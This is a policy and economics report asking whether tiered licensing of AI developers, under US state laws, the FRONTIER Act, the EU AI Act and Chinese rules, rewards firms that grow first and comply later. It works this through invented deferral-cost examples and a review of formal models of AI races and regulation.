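# Would tiered licensing reward AI developers that grow first and comply later?

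## What is tiered licensing, and which AI rules already have tiers?

Under tiered licensing, a firm needs official permission to carry on an activity, and the conditions of that permission become stricter as the firm grows. Many countries regulate finance this way. A small payments company holds a limited licence with modest capital requirements, while a deposit-taking bank holds a full one. Since 2023, legislators and campaigners have proposed licences for AI developers as well. Several governments already sort AI developers into classes with different duties, though most of those duties do not amount to licensing.

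Lighter rules for small firms are meant to let newcomers enter a market that full compliance would price them out of, and to give regulators time to watch a new technology before they write detailed rules for it. Critics worry that if a firm has few duties while it is small, it may do best to grow as fast as it can and comply later, when it has the money and perhaps the political weight to do so on good terms. This report examines whether tiered licensing for AI would favour developers that do this, either by growing under the lighter tiers or by growing without the permission they need.

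### Licences, registrations and tiers

A licence is an official permission without which an activity is unlawful, however carefully a firm carries it out. The authority can refuse the licence, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. Registration and disclosure duties are weaker because they do not make the activity depend on anyone's approval. A registration duty requires a firm to enrol with an authority, and a disclosure duty requires it to publish or report certain facts, such as its safety procedures or its accidents. Audit duties belong with disclosure duties as long as a bad audit does not by itself stop the firm from operating.

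The distinction affects what happens to a firm that complies late. It can often fix neglected paperwork by hiring staff and writing the documents, but without a required licence it may be unable to operate legally until a regulator grants one.

A tiered regime sorts firms or models into classes, called tiers, and gives each tier its own set of duties. A threshold is the measured value at which a firm or model enters a tier with heavier duties. AI laws mostly use revenue and training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Both are only proxies for danger. Lawmakers write training compute as a power of ten, so 10^26 operations means a one followed by 26 zeros. A frontier developer is a firm that has trained, or begun to train, a model above a compute threshold set by law.

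A grace period is the time a firm has to comply after it crosses a threshold. It does not include the time the firm spends below the threshold, which is usually much longer and during which the firm has no extra obligations.

### Three kinds of conduct

Much of the suspicion of tiers rests on the idea of regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a business so that it faces lighter rules than its economic substance would call for. The American legal scholar Victor Fleischer gave the standard account in *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010). Legal categories never match economic reality exactly, and arbitrage exploits the gap. Fleischer described three sources of such gaps: two regimes may treat the same transaction differently, one regime may treat two economically identical transactions differently, or the law may treat a transaction differently tomorrow than it does today. The third, which Fleischer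 called time inconsistency, is closest to the worry about AI tiers. A developer exploits it by rushing a model to market before a statute takes effect.

A firm can use a lighter tier lawfully without engaging in arbitrage. A start-up with a handful of customers bears few duties because the legislature decided that firms of its size should. Its legal status matches its actual operations, and it does nothing improper if it later grows and takes on the heavier duties when they fall due.

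A developer might instead restructure to remain in the tier, by splitting research and sales between two companies so that neither crosses a revenue threshold, or by stopping a training run just short of a compute threshold. These moves may be legal, but they create the gap between form and substance that Fleischer had in mind.

A firm can also operate without the required permission, breaking the law and betting that enforcement will come late or cost little. From here on, "growing first" means expanding under a lighter tier or without the required permission, and meeting the heavier duties only later. The term therefore covers both blameless and illegal conduct, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

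### Early proposals for AI licences

Licensing was once prominent in the American debate. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, says OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful frontier models in 2023. That same year, Sen. Blumenthal's office proposed a framework that would require developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, or of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of harmful incidents. The scheme would cover companies based on the sophistication of their models or the danger of the use, regardless of company size.

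ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, published a more elaborate plan in *A Narrow Path* (2024). The plan has three licences for separate activities, so the common description of it as a three-tiered licensing system is misleading. Developers would need a training licence to train models above a compute threshold, operators of large data centres and cloud services would need a compute licence, and firms that substantially extend an approved model's capabilities in a new product would need an application licence. A company that did all these things would need all three. A start-up with no revenue would need a training licence to train a very large model, just as Google would. Low revenue would therefore give a company little room to grow first and comply later, and any such room would come from staying below the compute thresholds.

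The American states that legislated afterwards chose tiers and left out the licences.

### The laws already on the books

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has two tiers. The base tier covers frontier developers, which train models using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The heavier tier covers "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. They must also publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The statute uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a developer that passes $500 million in March 2027 becomes large in January 2028, after an effective grace period of about nine months.

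New York's RAISE Act has the same basic structure. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both state laws use revenue only to define large developers, so a laboratory without sales can still be a frontier developer. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the state had opened registration for large developers before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and they can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

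Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers beginning in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, called it the first state law to require such audits. None of the three states requires developers to get approval before training or releasing a model.

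The European Union sets a lower compute threshold and no revenue threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

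A provider can try to rebut the European presumption by persuading the Commission that its model is harmless despite the compute used to train it. The Commission can also put a model below the compute threshold in the heavier tier on other grounds, such as its number of business users. A laboratory that sells nothing still enters that tier with its first big training run, so delaying revenue would not keep it out. The tier's duties are extensive, but the Act does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model, though the Commission can order restrictions on it afterward.

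China's rules come closest to a licence. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. At the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, ran two tracks. A provider with its own model went through a full filing, including review by the regulator, before opening the service to the public. A provider whose product only called a model that someone else had already filed could register with a local office instead. By then the Administration counted 302 filed services, and local offices had registered 105 applications that year.

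Chinese officials call the procedure a filing, but a provider cannot lawfully launch without completing it, so this report treats it as a licence in effect. The tracks do not depend on size. A company can grow first in a fairly innocent way by starting on the lighter track with a product built on another firm's model, then moving to full filing when it offers its own.

| Law | Entry to the heavier tier or track | What it adds | Time to comply | Is it a licence? |
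|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations and over $500 million revenue in the preceding calendar year | Published safety framework | No separate grace period; in force since January 2026 | No: disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer with over $500 million annual revenue | Registration, published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Law starts 1 January 2027 | No: registration and disclosure |
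| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Annual independent audit | Law starts in 2027, audits in 2028 | No: disclosure and audit |
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Notice to the Commission within two weeks | No: notification and continuing duties |
| China, Interim Measures | Public service built on the provider's own model | Full filing with regulatory review | Before public launch | In effect, yes |

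### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The most detailed tiered scheme for AI is in a bill that Congress has not passed, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, describes it as a national, risk-based framework.

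| Tier | Threshold | Main duties | Time to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Public report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours | No grace period for the model report |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI development spending in the past 36 months | Published safety framework, annual outside audit, registration with a fee | One year after enactment, or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later |
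| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI development spending in the past 36 months | Continuing assessment by a government-licensed verifier | One year after the first available verifier gets its licence, or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later |

Developers in each higher tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A developer's compliance costs therefore rise at each threshold it crosses.

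A developer in the base tier must still publish a model report before or at release, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and may not knowingly mislead in it. Violations carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and each day of a violation counts separately. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier developer's model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the developer's revenue. Catastrophic risk, as the bill defines it, involves a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping with weapons or escaping its developer's control, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage.

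Still, the base tier requires less than the model report's list of contents suggests. The report must describe each catastrophic risk assessment that the developer conducted under its safety framework, but only large developers are required to have a framework. A base-tier developer that has never written one can say very little in that part of the report.

A large developer must write the framework, publish it and comply with it, and these duties are enforceable. Every year an outside auditor with no financial stake in the developer checks whether it has followed its framework. The developer publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. It must also send the Commerce Department a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models.

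The registration clause in the FRONTIER Act comes closest to licence language. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file, and each day of non-compliance costs $10,000. But the statement contains the firm's names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and the clause gives the Commerce Department no ground to reject a truthful one, so this is registration in the sense defined above. A year without a statement would cost $3.65 million, roughly one per cent of the average yearly spending of a developer that only just qualifies as large.

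In the very large tier, the auditors do need licences. An independent verification organisation must obtain one from the Commerce Department before it can assess a very large developer, and must show that it is independent of the AI industry. Its task is harder than that of a large developer's auditor, because it must judge whether the firm's framework and precautions are good enough, rather than whether the firm followed its framework. It reports at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to describe its corrective actions, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on them. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. An unfavourable report does not automatically stop a release.

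### How a fast-growing developer would meet the thresholds

Under the bill, a developer counts as large only if it exceeds the revenue threshold and also reaches the spending threshold. A laboratory that spends $3 billion on research and sells almost nothing can therefore keep growing in the base tier for as long as its revenue stays low. An earlier draft, from June, was looser. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the $50 million revenue test was then part of the definition of a frontier developer, so a laboratory without sales would have been outside the scheme altogether. The July text moved the test to the second tier.

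*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, welcomes the public register of large developers because outsiders will finally see who operates at frontier scale. It mentions Safe Superintelligence, a start-up reputedly worth $32 billion whose website has about 320 words. But such a company would not appear in the register if its sales over three years were $50 million or less, however much it spent.

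The 36-month window gives fast-growing developers a modest advantage, even if none of them tries to game the rule. A developer with steady spending reaches $1 billion over three years if it spends about $333 million a year. If a developer doubles its spending every year, its three-year total is 1.75 times the latest year's spending (1 + ½ + ¼), so it reaches $1 billion only when it spends about $571 million a year. It therefore enters the heavier tier when its annual spending is about 70 per cent higher than the steady developer's, and growing by that much takes it about nine months. For the $10 billion threshold, the two annual figures are $3.3 billion and $5.7 billion.

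The FRONTIER Act counts spending on security and evaluation as well as on development and training. A developer that invests early in protecting and testing its models therefore moves slightly closer to the tier where such precautions become compulsory.

Restructuring would be harder, because the bill combines the revenue and spending of a developer and its affiliates. It also counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 threshold, so a developer could not stay under it by splitting training into stages. However, the bill's definition of an affiliate refers to control "through an intermediary", whereas the usual legal definition also covers direct control. A court might well read the bill's definition to include direct control, but a firm could argue that it doesn't.

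The grace periods favour incumbents more than newcomers. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 January 2027, a developer already large on that day would have until 1 January 2028 to publish a framework and retain an auditor, while one that first qualified in March 2029 would have 90 days. Very large developers would wait longer for assessment by licensed verifiers. The Commerce Department has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the assessment duty begins one year after it licenses a verifier with capacity to take on work. If the department used the full 180 days and then issued a licence immediately, the duty would begin about eighteen months after enactment, but it would not begin if no suitable organisation applied.

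Ninety days is a short time to build a compliance programme from nothing, so a prudent developer would start well before it crossed the threshold. The grace period therefore gives later entrants little reason to postpone compliance. Under this bill, most of the saving from growing first would come from a developer's years below $50 million of revenue or $1 billion of spending.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, and requires it to consider doing so at least every two years, but doesn't let it lower them. If better algorithms let a small developer build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could bring that developer into the base tier.

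### The revised bill and the SAFE AI Act

Trahan proposed a revised FRONTIER Act in November 2026, without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares it with two newer proposals. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so a developer would still face the thresholds of California, New York and Illinois alongside the federal ones. Hashim and colleagues judge the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards. The thresholds and dates above are from the July text.

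The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced the outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for certain unintended actions their models took against third parties.

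This is stronger than disclosure, but it is a licence only if the developer must wait for the Secretary's approval. If the developer may go ahead unless the Secretary objects, the government has a veto, which is closer to what Hashim and colleagues describe.

Unlike the tiered laws, the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Every threshold described so far is based on how big a developer or model has become, not how fast it grew.

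The draft's weak point is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary would receive emergency powers to halt development almost immediately. During those 18 months, any developer in the country could legally grow first and comply with those measures later. A developer that doubled its spending every year would be spending 2.8 times as much by the end of the delay as at the start.

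### Approval without a licensing law

While Congress considers these bills, the US administration already influences when companies release their most capable models, without a licensing statute. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, stating that it did not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them.

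Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes what happened next. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had requested the limit. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a general launch. The Center is a progressive advocacy group hostile to this administration, and its argument that OpenAI complied for fear of being treated like Anthropic is an inference about motive. OpenAI's own statements do establish that it changed a planned launch after the government's request.

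It is hard to say who falls under this practice. According to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, the order directed several agencies to set up, by 1 August, a classified process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models". The Center for American Progress describes covered models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration had still not published the framework in mid-October, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Conner also wrote the Center's analysis, so the two accounts are not independent.

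If that description is right, the practice has two tiers, and the boundary between them moves as the technology advances. A developer at the frontier negotiates its release with the government. A developer a generation behind can release its model freely, even if the same model would have needed clearance a year earlier. This gives a large advantage to developers that come second, regardless of their size.

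On 29 September 2026, the administration added a set of promises for the biggest companies by publishing an accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had signed. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its contents as voluntary commitments to safety practices. At the launch, the vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The signatories are now to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and have January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The date for hiring auditors is well ahead of the audits in Illinois. The accord also creates a tier based on who signed, since a rival of any size that did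 not sign has made no such promises.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would write approval into law, on 3 December 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as a full licensing regime under which companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model. They say it is in effect a formal version of the administration's current approach. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act.

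Of the American measures described here, only MONITOR would clearly make it a licensing offence to release an advanced model without approval. Under the state laws and the July FRONTIER text, a developer can break the law by failing to report, register or submit to an audit, but it doesn't need a licence to release a model. American AI developers can therefore already grow first lawfully. Building a market before getting permission to enter it would be unlawful only under a law like Schiff's.

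## When does it pay to grow first and comply later?

A firm gains by growing first if the compliance spending it avoids and the extra profit from faster growth are together worth more than the costs it expects later. This depends on how likely the firm is to survive until those costs come due, how much late compliance costs, and whether waiting breaks the law.

### The deferral model

Suppose a start-up can build the heavier tier's whole compliance programme now or wait until it has to ("deferral"). A firm that defers will later face a catch-up cost, the money it must spend to meet the heavier tier's duties after growing without them. It may have to hire specialists, reconstruct missing records, test models already on sale and perhaps retrain some of them. After that, its running costs are the same as those of a firm that complied from the start, so they don't affect the comparison.

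A payment due later costs a firm less in today's money. At a monthly discount rate of *r*, a dollar due in *t* months is worth D(*t*) = 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* today. The other terms are:

- *C*, the present cost of full compliance from the start
- *K*, the catch-up cost, due in month *T*
- *s*, the probability that the firm survives to month *T*
- *F*, a fine due in month *U*, and *p*, the probability that a surviving firm has to pay it
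- *G*, the expected present value of the extra profit from growing faster

The expected cost of deferral is *sK*D(*T*) + *spF*D(*U*) − *G*. Deferral wins when this is less than *C*, or equivalently when

*C* + *G* > *sK*D(*T*) + *spF*D(*U*).

Only firms that survive pay the costs on the right-hand side. A firm that fails in month 15 never pays to catch up, whereas one that complied early and then failed has lost that money, because incident-reporting procedures are harder to resell than computers. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which models AI regulation as a contest between developers, likewise treats compliance costs as unrecoverable.

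*G* is positive if deferring compliance frees money and engineers for the product, or lets the firm release it sooner. It is negative if customers want evidence of safety before they buy. Faster growth may also improve the firm's chance of survival. That raises the expected catch-up bill, but the firm is unlikely to be worse off, since the profits from surviving count towards *G*.

### An invented example

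In this invented example, full compliance costs a start-up $1 million a month for 24 months, while catching up on compliance in month 24 costs $20 million. Half of such firms survive to that month, and the discount rate is 1 per cent a month.

The 24 monthly payments have a present value of $21.24 million. D(24) is 0.788, so deferral has an expected cost of 0.5 × $20 million × 0.788, or $7.88 million. Deferral therefore saves $13.4 million before counting any growth benefit. It would stop saving money only if the catch-up cost reached about $54 million, more than twice what the early complier spends in total.

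This calculation assumes that an early complier pays for all 24 months even if it fails sooner, as a firm with fixed contracts might have to. If a firm can instead stop paying as soon as it fails, and failures are spread evenly over the two years, early compliance costs $15.9 million on average and deferral saves only $8.0 million.

Now suppose that deferral is unlawful and that a surviving firm has a 30 per cent chance of paying a fine in month 36. For simplicity, assume that every firm alive in month 24 survives to month 36. D(36) is 0.699, so each dollar of the fine costs the firm 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.699 in expectation, or about 10.5 cents. The fine must therefore reach about $127.5 million to remove the $13.4 million gain.

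Changing the chance of survival and the growth benefit gives very different break-even fines.

| Chance of surviving to month 24 | Saving before any growth benefit | Break-even fine with no growth benefit | Break-even fine with a $50 million growth benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $17.3 million | $330 million | $1,284 million |
| 50% | $13.4 million | $127.5 million | $604 million |
| 90% | $7.1 million | $37 million | $302 million |
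| 100% | $5.5 million | $26 million | $265 million |

Even a firm that is certain to survive saves $5.5 million by delaying compliance, because catching up costs $4 million less than two years of compliance and the bill comes later. The chance of survival has a limited effect on the saving, which cannot exceed the $21.2 million that early compliance costs. It has a much larger effect on the fine, because a high failure rate increases the saving and leaves fewer firms to punish.

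Growth profit, *G*, matters most because it has no upper limit. With even odds of survival, every extra $1 million of it raises the break-even fine by about $9.5 million. If the first firm to win users tends to keep them, *G* could be larger than every other term. But if early compliance would win the firm more than $13.4 million of profit from cautious customers, it should comply from the start, whatever the law requires. The discount rate has little effect, since doubling it to 2 per cent a month only reduces the saving to $12.7 million.

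### When waiting is lawful

For a firm growing lawfully in a lighter tier, the penalty term is zero, so deferring compliance pays whenever *C* + *G* > *sK*D(*T*). In the example, the firm keeps its $13.4 million however much fines increase.

Of a hundred start-ups like the one in the example, fifty fail. If full compliance were required from the first day, those fifty would spend about $1.1 billion, in present value, on programmes that would end when the firms failed. But the firm's calculation leaves out harm to other people before month 24. If a small developer's model can do serious damage, the lighter tier saves the developer money by leaving the public exposed to that risk.

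### Notches and gradual increases

In the example, the heavier duties arrive all at once, creating a notch, a point where a firm's total compliance cost jumps when it grows slightly. The economist Henrik Kleven, in *Bunching* (2016), contrasts notches with kinks. At a kink, each additional dollar of revenue begins to add more to the cost of compliance, but the total does not jump.

In another invented case, a heavier tier costs $12 million a year and begins at $500 million of revenue, and the firm makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. Growing from $500 million to $510 million brings in $2 million of profit but triggers $12 million of costs, leaving the firm $10 million worse off. It breaks even only when revenue reaches $560 million.

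Economists call this range the dominated region because a firm there would earn more by shrinking back to the threshold. An excess of firms just below a threshold, known as bunching, suggests that they are avoiding it. Some firms will still end up in the dominated region because they can't control their revenue exactly. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) includes such frictions in its model and reproduces the pattern economists observe, with a few firms in the dominated region.

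If the duties instead cost 2 cents for every dollar of revenue above $500 million, a firm with $510 million in revenue would pay $200,000 and keep $1.8 million of its extra profit. It would reach the same $12 million bill at $1.1 billion in revenue, but growing would never make it poorer.

Notches mainly deter slow-growing firms from crossing the threshold. A firm growing at 5 per cent a year takes more than two years to go from $500 million to $560 million in revenue. A firm that doubles its revenue every year takes two months, so it has reason to defer compliance and then grow straight past the threshold.

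*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges that most risks vary continuously while thresholds set discrete boundaries. Requirements that increased gradually would follow the risk more closely, but they would be harder to write and enforce, since a duty to publish a safety framework doesn't scale easily with revenue.

### Deterring firms that break the law

If a firm grows without a required permission, its expected profit must again include the penalty term. The standard theory of how penalties deter comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In it, people offend when they expect to gain more from the offence than they lose through punishment. To a first approximation, the expected punishment is its size multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine therefore deters a risk-neutral firm about as well as a certain fine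 of $100,000. Catching offenders costs public money, whereas raising a fine costs very little, so rare but heavy fines look attractive under this theory. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) surveys the later literature and applies the same framework to regulators and inspectors as well as police.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models when a company would comply with an Indian data law. The company complies if the annual cost is less than ρ(*F* + *L*), where *F* is the fine, *L* is the damage to its reputation and ρ is the probability that a breach occurs and the regulator detects and punishes it. In the paper's example, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, the fine is 2.5 billion, the reputational loss is 1 billion and ρ is 15 per cent. Breaking the law then has an expected cost of 525 million rupees, over five times the cost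 of complying. The company would comply even if ρ were 3 per cent. The paper's conclusion is that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine.

The start-up in the invented example also has a 15 per cent chance of paying the fine, since half of firms survive and 30 per cent of survivors pay. It reaches the opposite decision at any fine below $127.5 million. The decisions differ partly because the Indian fine is 25 times the annual cost of compliance, and partly because the one-year game has no growth benefit and no delay between the offence and the punishment.

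Heavy fines have a limited deterrent effect, especially on young firms. A start-up with $30 million in the bank can lose at most $30 million, however large the fine in the statute. Raising the fine beyond that adds no deterrence, so the authority has to catch offenders more often or sooner.

American penalties are far below the break-even figure of $127.5 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts that law's cap at $1 million per violation, so a court would have to punish 128 violations to reach that figure. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have capped penalties at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. A first-violation penalty could have reached $127.5 million only if the computing had cost at least $1.275 billion. The SB 53 cap may still be adequate for its purpose, since publishing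 a safety framework costs much less than $1 million a month.

### Growing until enforcement is costly

Becker's calculation treats the probability of punishment as set by the authorities, but some firms try to change it. Pollman and Barry (2017), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, describe businesses for which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. Such a company enters a legal grey area quickly and grows "too big to ban" before regulators can respond. If regulators do act, it mobilises its users for political support. Uber, for example, rallied its riders and drivers against local transport rules and, according to Pollman and Barry, used their support as leverage over politicians and regulators. Pollman and Barry think well-funded, scalable and highly connected businesses are most likely to try this.

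In the deferral model, *p* now falls as the firm grows, so growth that was already profitable also makes the firm harder to punish. If the start-up in the example wins enough loyal users to cut its chance of a fine from 30 to 10 per cent, the break-even fine triples to about $383 million. The company may also get the law rewritten and never pay the catch-up cost. A one-in-four chance of that cuts the expected catch-up bill from $7.9 million to $5.9 million.

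Size can also work against a company, because regulators notice a service with 50 million users sooner than one with 5,000, and the larger service's harms produce more complaints and lawsuits. Whether *p* rises or falls with growth depends on how strongly the company's users feel and whether enforcement would take the product away. A fine for a missing document leaves a chatbot running, so its users have little reason to protest. Withdrawing a licence would shut the chatbot down and give them a reason, so growing first and complying later threatens licensing more than it threatens disclosure rules.

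### Formal models of AI regulation

Economists and computer scientists have modelled several parts of this problem for AI, but none of the models described here includes tiers based on firm size.

Models of AI races are mostly about *G*. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on the economics of patent races and on earlier work by Armstrong and colleagues, who showed that the value of arriving first can weaken incentives for safety. By the same logic, the growth benefit depends on what rivals do. A firm that defers compliance gets ahead if everyone else complies early. If everyone defers, nobody gains much ground, but a firm that complied early on its own would fall behind.

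*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) asks when two profit-seeking developers would slow down without government intervention. In its model, each developer chooses a speed between zero and one, and a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a constant speed within that range. Once the leading developer is above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Firms that are level with each other pause if they are slightly above the threshold and race if they are far above it. Each further step above the threshold adds no more risk than the one before, which weakens the case for stopping late. This suggests that growing first could be hard to reverse, because a developer that intends to catch up on safety later may then find it more profitable to continue.

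*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a weak rule on one firm can reduce the safety of the final product. In the paper's game, a "generalist" builds a general-purpose model and a "specialist" adapts it for a particular use. The generalist first raises safety to β₀, and the specialist then raises it to β₁. In the simplest version, the product earns revenue equal to β₁, which the two firms share, and each firm pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds.

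With an equal split and no regulation, the generalist invests 0.25 and the specialist adds 0.25, for a final safety level of 0.5. Each earns 0.1875. If the regulator requires a level of 0.49 from the specialist alone, the generalist can invest nothing, because the specialist must make up the difference. Safety falls to 0.49, the generalist's profit rises to 0.245 and the specialist's drops to about 0.005. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety in this way, by about a quarter at worst.

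Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this type where both firms receive part of the revenue, some weak rule on the specialist backfires. They also show that regulation can help everyone. If the law requires 0.5 from the generalist and 1 from the specialist, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. Without the law, neither firm could have relied on the other to invest that much.

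The proof assumes that costs rise with the square of investment, that customers pay more for safer products, and that enforcement is strict enough that nobody breaks the rule. The rule could also backfire in numerical tests that added performance as a second attribute. But the game has no passage of time, no business failures and no firms growing from one tier to the next, so it can't show that deferring compliance benefits a firm. It does suggest that if low revenue keeps a model developer in a light tier while the large company selling its model bears strict duties, the developer may leave the safety work to that company.

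*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives a more optimistic account. Businesses that use a model bear some of the costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally increases the provider's investment in safety. Under those conditions, *G* could be small or negative, and developers would comply early to win customers. But the model assumes that the competing businesses are alike, while tiers give them different duties by design.

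Regulators could also try to design rules that firms have no reason to evade. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) studies mechanisms that lead providers to comply because of the outcomes they expect, without physically blocking a release. It derives a mathematical condition for such a mechanism to exist. If the condition fails, providers can combine evidence strategically to get around the rule. The result assumes that providers decide rationally before they enter the market, but under a tiered regime many firms enter first and face the demanding rules years later.

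### Is compliance too cheap to matter?

Frontier developers spend so much on their models that compliance costs might not influence them. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the AI policy non-profit The Future Society, supports this view. It estimates the cost of complying with a strict European Parliament draft of the AI Act, which differed from the final law. The estimate assumes five additional staff on San Francisco salaries, working for three months on a model trained with 10^24 operations and longer on bigger ones. It also includes outside evaluation, with a second attempt after a failed first one, and a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management.

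Compliance came to about €0.8 million for a model at 10^24 operations, or 1.34 per cent of the investment in it, and about €1.4 million at 10^26, or 0.07 per cent. The group used these results to argue for stricter rules. It made compliance look smaller by counting the full purchase price of the hardware, which put the investment in a 10^26 model at almost €2 billion. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* puts the cost of training at that threshold in 2023 at roughly $100 million. Compliance would be about 1.5 per cent of that, which is still small.

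*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add as much as 17 per cent to development costs, and argues that such costs encourage firms to circumvent the law. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats both figures and traces the 17 per cent to a 2021 estimate, made two years before the Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models. These figures are plausible for a small company with one regulated product, but they are little help in estimating the burden on a frontier developer, for which €400,000 is negligible. At the other extreme, according to *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.*, California's official economists expected a risk assessment under a privacy rule to take a business 120 hours in the first year at a blended wage of $56.40 an hour, or less than $7,000 in total.

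A fixed compliance cost takes up a smaller share of a developer's budget as the developer grows. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of training programmes for this year's frontier models in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and cites an estimate that the cost of the final training run has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. If a developer's training budget grows at that rate, waiting two years to comply means paying the same compliance bill from a budget almost six times as large. Compliance itself may also become cheaper. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will take over much of the testing, reporting and filing. If that halved the catch-up cost in the invented example to $10 million, deferring compliance would save $17.3 million instead of $13.4 million.

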